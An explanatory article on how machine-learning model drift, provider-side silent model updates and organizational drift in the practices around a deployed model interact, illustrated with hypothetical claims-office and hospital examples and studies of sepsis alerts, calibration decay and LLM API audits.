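# How machine-learning model drift and organizational drift interact

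## What can drift: the data, the model and the way people work

A machine-learning model is a program that derives its rule for turning inputs into answers from past examples, whereas in ordinary software a programmer writes the rule. A bank might use one to give card payments a fraud score, and a hospital might use one to get a probable diagnosis from a scan. Before using a model, an organization normally tests it and decides who will look at its output, when staff may overrule it, and where doubtful cases will go. Any judgement that the arrangement is safe enough is based on the model as tested and the way of working as agreed.

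*Model drift* is any change over time in a deployed model's performance or behavior. *Organizational drift* is a gradual, mostly unplanned shift in an organization's practices away from the ones that led someone to judge it safe. Statisticians and engineers study model drift, while sociologists and safety researchers study organizational drift, mostly with aircraft, ferries and chemical plants in mind.

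In a hypothetical insurer's claims office, a model approves or refuses 10,000 claims a month, and staff check its decisions before the letters go out. At first the model gets 500 claims (5%) wrong. Staff find and correct 400 of these errors, and the other 100 wrong letters reach customers. The staff's *catch rate*, the share of the model's errors that they find and correct, is therefore 80%. If they never change a correct decision, their *correction rate*, the share of all outputs that they change or reject, is 400 in 10,000, or 4%.

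### Drift in the world

Write X for the input, here the contents of a claim form, and Y for the correct answer, here whether the policy really covers the claim. The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency with which each pairing of input and correct answer turns up. It splits in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(Y|X) · P(X) = P(X|Y) · P(Y)

P(X) is how common each kind of input is. P(Y|X), read as "the probability of Y given X", is how likely each answer is to be correct for a given input. Training is meant to capture this relation.

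*Data drift* is a change in P(X). If P(Y|X) stays the same, statisticians call this covariate shift. *Expert-Driven Monitoring of Operational ML Models* (Leest, Raibulet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a web shop with a model that predicts whether a customer will leave, based on the customer's age and recent page visits. A marketing campaign aimed at young people then makes the shop's customers younger on average. A twenty-year-old who visits often is as likely to stay as before, so the model's rule still holds.

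*Label shift* is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. Far more of a doctor's patients have flu in January than in June, but flu causes much the same cough and fever in both months. By Bayes' theorem, P(Y|X) equals P(X|Y) · P(Y) / P(X), so when flu becomes more common, a patient with a cough is more likely to have it. Unless the symptoms alone determine the diagnosis, label shift therefore changes P(Y|X) too, and a model trained on summer patients will underestimate flu in winter.

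*Concept drift* is a change in P(Y|X), meaning that the same input now has a different correct answer. For example, after many residents leave a city, a three-bedroom flat there sells for less than the identical flat did a year earlier. In the web shop example, Leest and colleagues imagine a competitor launching a product line for young people. Young customers start to leave, their page visits change, and the boundary the model learned between customers who stay and customers who leave no longer fits. The shop's own campaign and the competitor's launch both shift the input data, so monitoring only the inputs cannot separate the harmless shift caused by the campaign from the harmful one caused by the launch.

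Drift terminology varies between papers, so readers have to check how each one defines its terms. Leest and colleagues, for example, use "data drift" as the umbrella term and "feature drift" for a change in P(X) alone.

Data drift need not reduce accuracy, and a short formula makes the reason plain. Let f(x) be the model's answer to input x. Then

error rate = Σ P(x) · P(Y ≠ f(x) | x), summed over all inputs x.

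The second factor is the model's error rate on inputs of kind x. If only P(X) changes, these error rates stay the same, and the overall error rate is their average with new weights. Suppose that 8,000 of the invented office's 10,000 monthly claims are simple, with 2.5% errors, and 2,000 are complicated, with 15% errors. That gives 200 plus 300 errors, the starting total of 500. If storms push the complicated claims up to 4,000 out of 10,000, the errors rise to 750. If the insurer stops selling the policy that produced most of the complicated claims and they fall to 1,000 out of 10,000, the errors drop to 375. If the only change is that claimants get younger, and the model errs equally often at every age, the number of errors stays the same.

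By the same formula, data drift is dangerous when it brings in inputs that hardly occurred before, because nobody has measured the second factor for them. Concept drift changes the second factor directly, which usually makes a model fitted to the old relation perform worse.

### Drift at the provider

The model itself, f in the formula, can also change. A model that an organization trains and hosts gives the same answers to the same inputs until somebody retrains it or alters the software around it. Many organizations instead rent a model, sending each input to a provider's computers and receiving the answer back.

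*Provider drift* occurs when a provider changes the behaviour of a model that the user has bought in. In *version drift*, the name still refers to the same model, but the provider serves it differently, for instance with different settings or a different filter on the answers. In *product drift*, the provider replaces or retires the model behind the name, or redirects the name to another model.

Provider drift can happen even when nothing changes on the user's side. In the claims office, the customers, policies and law might be the same in April as in March, with P(X, Y) unchanged, yet a claim that was refused in March is paid in April. Comparing April's inputs with March's would not reveal the change. A provider's update may even lower the overall error rate while moving the remaining errors to claims where nobody expects them. This matters a good deal if people downstream have learned to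 check only the claims where errors used to occur.

### Drift in the organization

The best-known picture of organizational drift comes from the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen. In *Risk management in a dynamic society*, Rasmussen (1997) describes the possible ways of doing a job as a space with three boundaries. The firm goes bankrupt beyond the first, the workload becomes unacceptable beyond the second, and the work becomes unsafe beyond the third. Within these boundaries people constantly vary their methods, and Rasmussen compares the small local variations to the Brownian motion of gas molecules. But workers discover methods that take less effort and managers press for methods that cost less, and both pressures push the work away from the first two boundaries and toward the safety boundary.

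Nobody notices this drift, Rasmussen argues, because hazardous systems have several defences, and a breach of one has no immediate visible effect while the others hold. How far one worker can safely relax precautions therefore depends on which defences people in other departments have already weakened. He traces the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrügge to decisions about vessel design, cargo, passenger numbers and scheduling, made by people who were each saving time or money in their own area and could not see the whole system.

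Having people check a model's decisions is one such defence. In the invented claims office, where 5% of decisions are wrong and the errors are spread at random, if a clerk approves ten decisions without reading them, there is about a 60% chance that all ten are right (0.95 to the tenth power). The clerk saves half an hour, and usually nothing happens. When an error does lead to a complaint, the complaint may arrive weeks later at another desk.

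Rasmussen relies on court reports of accidents as evidence, including Bhopal, Flixborough and Chernobyl. *Modeling Rasmussen's Dynamic Modeling Problem* presents a computer simulation of his concept that reproduces the drift he described. This is a reason to think the mechanism is coherent, but a simulation cannot establish how many real organizations drift or how fast.

Snook's *Friendly Fire* examines a single case. On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force fighters shot down two US Army helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 peacekeepers on board. After almost two years, investigators had found no culprit. Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organizational behaviour, argues that everyone had behaved much as theory would predict. He attributes the shootdown to *practical drift*, "the slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure".

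Practices at NASA drifted even though people followed the written procedure. In *Theorizing disaster* (2004), the sociologist Diane Vaughan looks back on her study of the space shuttle Challenger. The shuttle disintegrated 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, when rubber seals called O-rings failed in a booster joint. Vaughan had chosen the case as an example of rule-breaking because the presidential commission had reported violations, but she found in the archives that the alleged violations complied with NASA's rules. For instance, the commission had been angry that a manager kept "waiving" a launch constraint, but a waiver at NASA was a signed document recording that an extra review had taken place.

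Vaughan found a sequence that repeated from launch to launch, rather than misconduct. Engineers saw O-ring damage after a flight, treated it as a possible sign of danger, analysed it, and then reclassified it as an acceptable risk. The first such decision set a numerical standard, and after a successful mission that standard became the precedent for flying with damage again. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*. She explains its persistence partly by cost and schedule pressures that engineers had come to regard as ordinary, and partly by what she calls structural secrecy. The organization's layers reduced the information passed upward, so that thick packages of risk charts had shrunk to two pages by the time they reached the top review.

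An audit against the written rules can in principle detect drift like that in Snook's case, where practice departed from those rules. It would find no violation in a case like Vaughan's, where the standard itself changed with formal approval at every step. Both could happen in the claims office. Clerks might stop opening attachments that the manual tells them to open. Or a committee might meet each quarter, note that last quarter's uncorrected errors caused no scandal, and raise the number of errors it tolerates.

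Sidney Dekker, another safety researcher, generalized these ideas as *drift into failure*, in which operations move slowly toward the edge of safety. The movement comes from everyday trade-offs made under scarcity and competition, and the system is too opaque for the people inside to see it. *Drifting into failure* (Dekker and Pruchnicki, 2014) connects this idea to an older theory of man-made disasters, whose term for the stretch of rising and essentially unrecognized risk before an accident is the "incubation period".

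Researchers in this literature start from disasters and reason backwards, and investigators rarely examine organizations that cut the same corners without an accident. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* notes that the report on the loss of a second shuttle in 2003 echoed the findings on Challenger, but both accidents happened at the same agency. The case studies are therefore poor evidence of how often drift ends in harm, though they are good evidence of how it can happen.

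The objection applies fully to the newest use of the idea. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) extend Vaughan's concept to the companies that build advanced AI. They argue that four mechanisms are present there: production pressure, the habit of treating past success as proof of safety, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. They call their contribution conceptual rather than empirical, and concede that the same signs would fit organizations that are learning under difficult conditions. To tell the two apart, they suggest reading successive versions of the companies' safety policies to see whether revisions follow new safety information, which would point to learning, or competitors' moves, which would point to normalization. Nobody has yet shown which pattern holds.

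Barkett and colleagues write about developers. An organization that only uses a model has its own practices, which can drift whether or not the developer's do. *Practice drift* is organizational drift in the daily work around a model: who checks its output, how closely, and what the output is used for. The catch rate is the most direct measure of the checking, but it doesn't measure changes in how the output is used. For example, a claims office may keep checking as carefully as before but start using the model's refusals as grounds for fraud investigations, a purpose nobody tested them for.

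### Who keeps watch

*MLOps monitoring* (machine-learning operations monitoring) is the routine technical tracking of a deployed model's inputs, outputs, accuracy and service, including response times and failed requests. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (Paleyes, Urma and Lawrence, 2022) surveys published accounts of machine-learning projects and puts monitoring and updating in the last of four stages, after data preparation, model training and verification. Machine-learning engineers usually do this work, taking turns on call to respond to alerts. Leest and colleagues point out that other teams have often built the models, and that the engineer on call may know little about the business the models serve. An engineer at the claims office can see that refusals jumped on Tuesday, but may need someone from the claims department to explain that a storm on Monday was the cause.

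*Safety management* is the set of procedures by which an organization finds hazards, approves changes, reports incidents and checks that its safeguards work. One part of it, *management of change*, requires a review before anyone alters a process, a tool or a staffing arrangement. Managers and safety officers run safety management inside the organization, while regulators are outside it. In an insurer, much of the work would go to compliance and operational-risk staff. Rasmussen describes a hierarchy that runs from the work itself up through management and the company to regulators and government. Rules and plans pass down, and logs, incident reports and safety reviews pass up. Each level can act only on the information it receives from below, which can be incomplete because the engineer's dashboard doesn't show how long a clerk looked at a claim and changes in P(Y|X) aren't included on the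 clerk's incident form.

### Four combinations

With the model either fixed or changing, and practice either fixed or changing, there are four situations. In the invented claims office they look like this:

| | Practice fixed | Practice changing |
|---|---|---|
| **Model fixed** | The arrangement as first judged safe: 500 errors a month, of which staff catch 400 | The model still makes 500 errors, but staff read faster, or rely on the output for more |
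| **Model changing** | The errors grow, shrink or move to other claims, while staff check exactly as before | The errors change and so does the checking |

No office stays exactly the same for a month, but treating the model or working practice as fixed is a useful simplification. If staff consistently catch 80% of the errors, a manager who counts 400 corrections can infer that the model made about 500. If the model consistently makes 500 errors, the same count implies that staff catch 80% of them. When both are changing, the manager can't determine either the number of errors or the catch rate from the count of corrections alone.

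## When a model decays under unchanged procedures

An organization can train and test a model, then choose an alert cut-off, a team size and instructions to suit the scores the model produced in testing. If the model and the procedure stay the same but the patients, customers or measuring instruments change, the scores change too, and the procedure fits them less well even if everybody follows it exactly.

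### A fixed cut-off

In a hypothetical hospital, a model scores 1,000 patients a day for the risk of a dangerous infection. The scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The hospital sets the alert cut-off at 1.645, which 5% of scores exceed, so nurses get an average of 50 alerts a day. Each alert takes ten minutes to assess. Because the daily number varies by chance, the hospital employs enough nurses to assess 60.

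Then the average score rises by 0.25. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, list many ordinary events that could have such an effect. A laboratory may adopt a more sensitive blood test, for example, or an update to the records software may change the definition of a variable that the model uses. The spread of the scores stays the same, but the share above the cut-off becomes

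1 − Φ(1.645 − 0.25) = 1 − Φ(1.395) ≈ 8.2%,

where Φ(z) is the proportion of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. The nurses now get 82 alerts instead of 50.

A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation is small, but it has a large effect because the cut-off is in the upper tail of the curve, where the patients who newly cross it are numerous compared with those already above it. Even a shift of 0.1 produces 61 alerts, one more than the team can handle. A wider spread has a similar effect. If the mean stays at 0 and the standard deviation grows to 1.2, there are 85 alerts.

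The ten hours of nursing time that covered 60 alerts must now cover 82. The nurses can either leave 22 alerts unread or spend a little over seven minutes on each of the 82, but the instructions permit neither. Before the increase, the daily count would have exceeded 60 by chance on roughly one day in fifteen, assuming that patients' scores are independent. It now exceeds 60 almost every day.

Standard advice is to match the size of a team to the expected number of alerts. Ackerman, Barash and colleagues (2022), in *Theory and Practice of Quality Assurance for Machine Learning Systems*, give the example of a customer-service chatbot. Once a firm knows that the chatbot passes up to 10% of calls to human agents, it can work out how many agents it needs. They also warn that a change in the kinds of calls could push the share well above 10%.

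Scores can also fall. A drop of 0.25 cuts the hospital's alerts from 50 to 29. The nurses have less work that week and no reason to complain, but if as many patients are ill as before, some of the 21 who no longer trigger an alert probably need treatment.

The shift can also change what an alert means. Suppose the nurses' handbook gives the infection rate among flagged patients as 30%, because 15 of the original 50 had the infection. If the scores rose only because the laboratory changed its test, the patients are no sicker than before, and the 32 extra alerts come from patients who would previously have scored just below the cut-off. If 5 of those patients have the infection, then 20 of the 82 flagged patients are infected, or 24% rather than the 30% given in the handbook.

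If the scores rose because the patients are sicker, and each score still means what it used to, around 30% of the 82 will be infected. In that case the handbook is right and the hospital is short of nurses. A change of test would produce the same number of alerts, and in either case raising the cut-off to 1.895 would bring the number back to 50. If the test changed, the higher cut-off repairs the procedure, because it selects the same patients that the old cut-off would have selected under the old test. But if the patients are sicker, it withholds an alert from 32 people whose risk would have triggered one a month earlier.

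### Ranking and calibration

A model's *discrimination*, or ranking ability, is how well it places people who will have some event above people who won't. The usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which clinical researchers also call the c-statistic. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change when a new test adds exactly 0.25 to every score.

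*Calibration* is the agreement between predicted risks and actual frequencies. If a model gives each of 100 patients a 30% risk, about 30 of them should have the event. Any cut-off on a predicted risk relies on this agreement. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of doctors who suggest a biopsy when the risk of high-grade prostate cancer is at least 10%. If the model overestimates the risk, they will suggest many unnecessary biopsies, even if it ranks patients well by risk.

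EuroSCORE is a model that predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011, its AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline. Over the same years, patients got older and more of them had recently had a heart attack. The average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, but the actual death rate fell from 4.1% to 2.8%, so the model overstated the risk by a factor of about 1.4 at the start and 2.7 at the end. A hospital that reserved an intensive-care bed for everyone above a fixed predicted risk would have reserved more beds over time, even as those patients' need for them fell.

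A model that ranks patients well but has lost its calibration still has uses. *Validation, Calibration and Transparency, More than Accuracy* (2026), an appraisal of AI tools against drug-resistant infections, accepts that such a model can rank patients for review or work at a fixed cut-off whose error rates have been measured on external data. It cannot support a cut-off that assumes a score of 0.3 means a 30% risk. The measured error rates, however, hold only while the scores don't shift. A hospital could instead flag the 50 highest-scoring patients each day. This would keep the workload constant, and the same patients would be flagged if all scores shifted equally, but the hospital would still flag only 50 patients a day during an epidemic.

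### Sepsis alerts in the spring of 2020

Many American hospitals were using a model from Epic Systems, a maker of hospital records software, to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In the first weeks of COVID-19, the cut-off for alerts stayed fixed while conditions at these hospitals changed suddenly, mainly because the patients were different. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts between November 2019 and April 2020. They applied a cut-off score of 6 throughout and counted at most one alert per patient per day.

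In each of the eight weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, the model flagged 9% or 10% of patients a day. Three weeks after the first cases, it flagged 21%. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, so the number of patients had fallen by 35%, from 10,159 to 6,634. Even so, the model produced 1,363 alerts a day, up from 953 three weeks before the first cases. Nurses at the University of Michigan said they were getting too many alerts, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient.

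It is less clear that the alerts were wrong. Finlayson and colleagues, one of whom chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off, call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had changed the relation between fever and bacterial sepsis, which would be concept drift. Wong and colleagues point out that the cancelled operations and the sicker patients who remained can explain the higher share of alerts, which would be data drift. Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and the letter by Finlayson and colleagues gives no accuracy figures. The two papers share an author and do not necessarily conflict, since both kinds of drift may have been present.

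The distinction may not have mattered much to a nurse with too many alerts. The instructions were also outdated. Many sepsis procedures assume a bacterial infection, Wong and colleagues note, so even an accurate alert could prompt steps that did not suit a patient with COVID-19.

### Slower decay

Without a pandemic, decay can take years. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, used 2003 admissions to US veterans' hospitals to build seven models that predict a sudden loss of kidney function in hospital, then tested them on each of the next nine years. All seven kept their ability to rank patients by risk, with an AUROC of roughly 0.75, but increasingly overpredicted that risk. The overprediction was strongly linked to changes in the rate of kidney injury, which fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period, according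 to Van Calster and colleagues.

If the injury had become rarer and nothing else had changed, the label-shift formula implies that the odds of injury at any given score would be multiplied by about 0.79, the same factor as the overall odds. A score that meant a 30% risk in 2003 would mean about 25% at the end of the study period, and the order of the patients would be the same. This calculation is not a finding of the study, in which the patients also grew older and took more medicines. The study ran the models on past records, so no doctor had acted on the predictions, and treatment prompted by the models cannot explain the falling rate.

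Davis and colleagues found that overprediction grew in the regression models but stayed small in the random forest (which averages many decision trees) and the neural network. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017), a thesis on the same hospitals, also reports less calibration drift in those two methods when predicting death within 30 days, though one form of regression did about as well as the random forest. But *From Logistic Regression to Foundation Models* (2025), a review, describes a study of hospital readmissions in which ordinary logistic regression stayed calibrated while random forests and other tree-based models became less well calibrated. An organization therefore can't safely assume that either family of models will stay calibrated longer.

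Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, ran a much broader experiment. They fitted four standard types of model to each of 32 datasets on weather, flight delays, waits for hospital examinations and share prices. They then simulated many deployments for each of the 128 dataset-model pairs. Each time, they trained the model on one year of data up to a random date, tested it on data from a later random date, and divided the later error by the error at training. They left out datasets with abrupt changes and models that predicted badly from the start, but still observed degradation in 91% of the pairs.

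That percentage is weak evidence of how quickly models decay or how much harm the decay does. It combines models whose error rose gradually with models whose error jumped after a long period of good results, and no organization was relying on any of them. Eleven of the datasets are share prices, which can soon move outside the range covered by a single year of training data. The experiment is stronger evidence that models can decay even when the data look calm. Some models also kept a reasonable average error while their individual errors became much more variable, so a manager who watched only the average would have seen no problem.

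*Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four models for 18 to 24 months while they were in use at one large healthcare organization. Nobody changed the models or their cut-offs in that time. The table gives the AUROC and the *calibration slope*, which is 1 in a well-calibrated model. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, with high risks overestimated and low risks underestimated.

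| What the model predicts | AUROC: before launch, first 6 months, later | Calibration slope: before launch, first 6 months, later |
|---|---|---|
| Patient will need intensive care | 0.82, 0.81, 0.78 | 1.01, 0.88, 0.71 |
| Sepsis | 0.80, 0.79, 0.75 | 0.99, 0.86, 0.69 |
| Diagnosis in outpatient clinics | 0.84, 0.83, 0.82 | 1.02, 0.93, 0.85 |
| Bad outcome within 30 days of a scan | 0.86, 0.83, 0.79 | 1.03, 0.95, 0.89 |

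In the intensive-care and sepsis models, calibration deteriorated before ranking. Their calibration slopes fell by 0.13 in the first six months while AUROC fell by only 0.01, so a team that checked only ranking would have seen almost no change. The scan model's ranking, however, lost about a fifth of its advantage over guessing. Calibration is often more fragile, but ranking can also decay badly.

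Some of the loss may have causes other than ageing. Averaged over the four models, the slope was 0.08 below its pre-launch value in the first three months, 0.11 below in the first six and 0.14 below in the first nine. A straight line through those averages suggests that the slope was already about 0.05 below at launch. This rough calculation from rounded figures suggests that part of the gap came from moving the models from test data to live data. Treatment that the models prompted may also have prevented some of the predicted events, making the predictions look too high. Kopanitsa found that missing and late inputs tracked the loss of calibration more closely than patient demographics did, so changes in how staff record data may be part of the cause. The study has one author, covers one organization and does not identify the four systems, so its rates of decay are poor guides to decay elsewhere.

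*Algorithmovigilance in AI-Based Oral-Health Surveillance* (2026) describes a similar pattern over a longer period in health-survey data. Researchers froze a model of severe tooth loss in 2016 and tested it up to 2024. Its AUROC fell slightly, from 0.864 to 0.850. The predicted number of cases was almost exactly right in 2016 but about 27% too high by 2024.

*Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) trained a sepsis model on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010 and applied it to patients from 2017 to 2019, with the alert cut-off fixed at 10% risk. Per 100 patients, 11 of whom had sepsis, the model missed one more case and raised seven more false alarms than it had on patients from the earlier period, so staff would get six more alerts overall. The model also ranked patients less accurately, with the AUROC for sepsis down by as much as 0.09,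 so recalibrating the scores would not have fully fixed the problem.

### Models that last

Vela and colleagues found that the errors of some hospital and weather models stayed almost level for several years, although the hospital data drifted downward and the weather changed with the seasons. On the same data, a neural network began to fail after performing well for a year, while a simple linear model remained accurate. They conclude that an organization cannot decide when to retrain from data drift alone.

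*Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (2025) reports relatively minor drift between 2016 and 2019 in a risk model that the US Veterans Health Administration uses across the country. It treats the years around the start of the pandemic separately, as a period of sudden drift. It cautions that gradual drift may be greater in hospitals with more diverse patients or faster-changing care.

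Even a real loss of calibration may do no harm. Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tested models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at different hospitals. The AUROC did not change significantly over the years. Calibration shifted in some of the sepsis and delirium models, but their clinical usefulness did not change in a decision curve analysis, which credits a model for correct alerts and subtracts a penalty for false ones. A patient whose predicted risk is 50% when it should be 40% is above a 10% cut-off either way and gets the same care. However, the analysis assumes that somebody can respond to every alert, so it does not account for a team that can handle only 60.

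These differences make it hard to choose a retraining date in advance. Davis and colleagues advise organizations to respond to periods of rapid drift and not rely only on updates at fixed intervals. A review every January would probably have found little to correct in the veterans' risk model in 2018. In 2020, the review would have taken place about two months before the sepsis alerts began to climb.

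## When the provider changes the model

A hospital that runs its own sepsis model knows when the model last changed because its staff changed it. An organization that rents a model usually identifies it only by a name in its software, and the provider can change almost everything behind that name at any time.

### What can change behind a name

Most of the evidence concerns large language models, which generate text. Firms sell access to them through an API (application programming interface), which lets a buyer's software call the model. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) lists the changes that a provider can make. It can train the model further, which alters the weights (the numbers learned in training). It can store the weights less precisely to make the model cheaper to run (quantization). It can also change the system around the weights, for example by rewriting the system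 prompt (standing instructions that the model receives before the user's text), tightening a safety filter, cutting the computing time allowed for each answer, or sending some requests to other machines. If the provider changes a default setting, the new value applies to every buyer who never chose one.

A provider can also change the model behind a name. An alias such as gpt-5 points to whichever version the provider currently recommends, whereas a dated snapshot such as gpt-5-2025-08-07 should stay fixed. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat worked without interruption while the company moved it through ten documented releases in nineteen months. All nine model providers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample offer dated or numbered names, but only two publish a central list of which snapshot each alias currently points to.

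*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) distinguishes version drift, in which a name still refers to the same model, from product drift, in which it refers to a different one. Google caused product drift on 8 October 2026, when it began sending requests for gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. Anthropic's redeployment of its Fable 5 model on 1 July 2026 was version drift, because the company added a new safety filter but kept the same weights.

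Buyers mostly have to rely on the provider to tell them which kind of change has occurred. The API's response may include a model name, but the provider fills it in. Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that lets an outsider confirm that the model it is running is the one in its published safety tests. Such a check is technically possible. Replicate, a hosting firm, labels each deployment with a hash, a code computed from the content, so any change produces a different label.

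The same model can also behave differently depending on which service a buyer uses. By default, Microsoft's Azure service applies a content filter that OpenAI's own API does not. Retirement dates differ too. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API in April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock listed the model for another 143 days.

### The same model a year later

An audit of a rented model describes what one model name returned on one date. To find out how long such results stay true, Facchini had language models act as venture capital investors. In each call, the model read a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how many euros. Facchini kept the pitch the same within each comparison and varied the founder's name and university. The 36 names each signalled a gender and one of six origins, and the six universities each signalled an elite or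 non-elite education in one of three countries. Facchini ran each of the 216 combinations 25 times, so auditing one model on one pitch took 5,400 calls. The whole project took 248,400 calls over 13 months.

The first audit, in September 2025, covered four models. A year later, their providers had retired two of them, and a hosting firm had withdrawn a third from the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's dated snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under the same name. Facchini sent it the same prompts again, using a file byte-for-byte identical to the one from 2025.

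That precaution matters because trivial changes in wording can change a language model's answers. Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, asked models whether they approved of an action and, separately, whether they opposed it. One model's answers depended heavily on the words "yes" and "no" themselves, and to a lesser extent on which option came first. An auditor who rephrased a question between two audits could easily mistake this effect for drift.

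In both years, gpt-4.1 gave more money to founders from elite universities, but the gap fell from 16,950 to 12,966 euros. Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, fell from 0.47 to 0.37. An advantage of 0.30 for French names over white American names disappeared. The penalty for attending a Chinese university shrank by 60%, and the penalty for attending a British one shrank by 79%.

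Facchini tracked nine such contrasts and tested them together. If Δ₁ to Δ₉ are the changes in the nine contrasts between the two years, the null hypothesis is

Δ₁ = Δ₂ = … = Δ₉ = 0.

The test statistic measures how far the nine estimated changes lie from zero as a group, given their uncertainty. It was F(9, 35) = 3.29 (p = 0.005). If nothing had changed, a value at least this large would turn up in about one of every 200 audits.

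None of the nine changes is statistically significant by itself under the stricter of Facchini's two tests. The 5,400 calls use only 36 names, and a model may respond to one name in the same unusual way in every call. Facchini therefore treated the names as the independent units and corrected for testing nine contrasts. After that correction, the p-values are 0.585 for the fall in the elite gap and 0.131 for the disappearance of the French advantage. The audit is evidence that the overall pattern changed, but it doesn't establish which part changed.

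Even the joint result needs some caution. Tests of this kind tend to produce too many false positives when there are few independent units. Facchini used a resampling method to guard against this for the single contrasts, but the published figure for all nine together comes from an ordinary F test. In 2025 the software did not record which model OpenAI reported using, so the evidence that it was gpt-4.1 is the saved program code. Facchini also settled on the hypotheses after collecting the data from both years.

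A repeat in October 2026, five weeks after the second audit, found an elite gap of 0.38, compared with 0.37 in September. That makes random variation between runs a less likely explanation for the larger change over the year. But for three of the nine contrasts, the change over five weeks was more than half as large as the change over the year, and a single repeat isn't enough to establish how much the model normally varies. It is also impossible to determine the cause from the outputs. OpenAI may have served the same weights differently, or it may have served another model under the dated name.

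Facchini also compared the four original models with the successors that their providers offered in 2026. The pattern of the nine contrasts differed in all four pairs, though three of the pairs compare an audit from 2025 with one from 2026, which mixes the effects of replacement and time. DeepSeek's older model funded elite founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders and, when it did invest, gave them 30,435 euros more. Its successor funded them 33 points more often but gave them only 9,403 euros more. If a fund had learned from the first audit to check the amounts, it would have seen that gap shrink by about two-thirds even as the gap in how often founders were funded grew.

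### How common silent changes are

A yearly audit can't show when a model changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a test cheap enough to run every hour. Before a language model picks a token, it assigns a probability to every candidate, and some APIs return the logarithms of the highest ones. The test sends the single letter "x", asks for one token in reply, and records the 5 to 20 log probabilities that come with it.

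These numbers fluctuate even between identical requests, because the provider processes each request in a batch with other customers' requests and may use different chips each time. The test therefore compares averages. For each token i, let aᵢ be its average log probability in one set of responses and bᵢ its average in a later set. With n tokens in all, the test statistic is

S = (1/n) · Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|.

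To judge whether S is large, the researchers pool the responses, repeatedly split them at random into two groups, and count how often a random split gives an S at least as large as the observed one. If that rarely happens, something about the served model has probably changed.

The researchers first tried the method on five small open models they had deliberately altered. It could detect changes as slight as a single step of further training. Hourly testing at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents a year, compared with $332 for a method that uses exam questions.

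They then followed 189 endpoints at ten providers for more than four months, where an endpoint is one model as served by one provider. They used a stricter rule, flagging a change only if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. The rule flagged 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and which buyers might expect to be especially stable. None of the 37 occurred at OpenAI's 19 endpoints.

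The changes are only suspected, because there is no record of what the providers did. When the researchers asked some of them, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. A flagged change also does not mean that the answers got worse. At one endpoint the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. The test can also miss changes that do not affect the first token, and only 23% of the endpoints that the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return log probabilities.

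The researchers watched the endpoints for a combined 42.8 years and found 37 changes, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Rates ranged from 2.2 a year at Fireworks to zero at OpenAI. At the average rate, OpenAI's endpoints would have changed about six times in their combined 6.9 years of observation, and the chance of seeing no changes would have been about 0.3%, so they were probably steadier than most. But a count of zero is still compatible with a rate of up to about 0.43 a year, which would give an endpoint roughly a one-in-three chance of changing within a year. These calculations assume that endpoints change independently, and the uncertainty is greater if a provider changes several at once.

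Facchini's result for gpt-4.1 doesn't contradict the zero that Chauvin and colleagues found at OpenAI. Their monitoring stopped in 2025, whereas Facchini's comparison runs to September 2026. Their alarm, set at 12 standard deviations, also misses small shifts, which might still move an investment by a few thousand euros. OpenAI acknowledges in its documentation, as Facchini summarizes it, that it changes its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can change the same model's output. Any such changes during the monitoring were too small to trigger the alarm. Facchini's result may also be partly noise. Neither study measured how often a silent change alters the decisions that buyers rely on.

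Other work from 2026 gives reasons to doubt that a model stays the same under a fixed name, though none of it settles how often such models drift. In Facchini's five-week repeat, the elite gap of claude-fable-5-1 rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under an unchanged name, and the rise held after the correction. But the October run sped up sharply partway through, which suggests that Anthropic changed how it was serving the model, and Facchini can't tell whether the rise was lasting or just noise. Huang, who ran 1.35 million trials on ten models, treats the date of serving as part of what was measured, along with the model version and the request settings.

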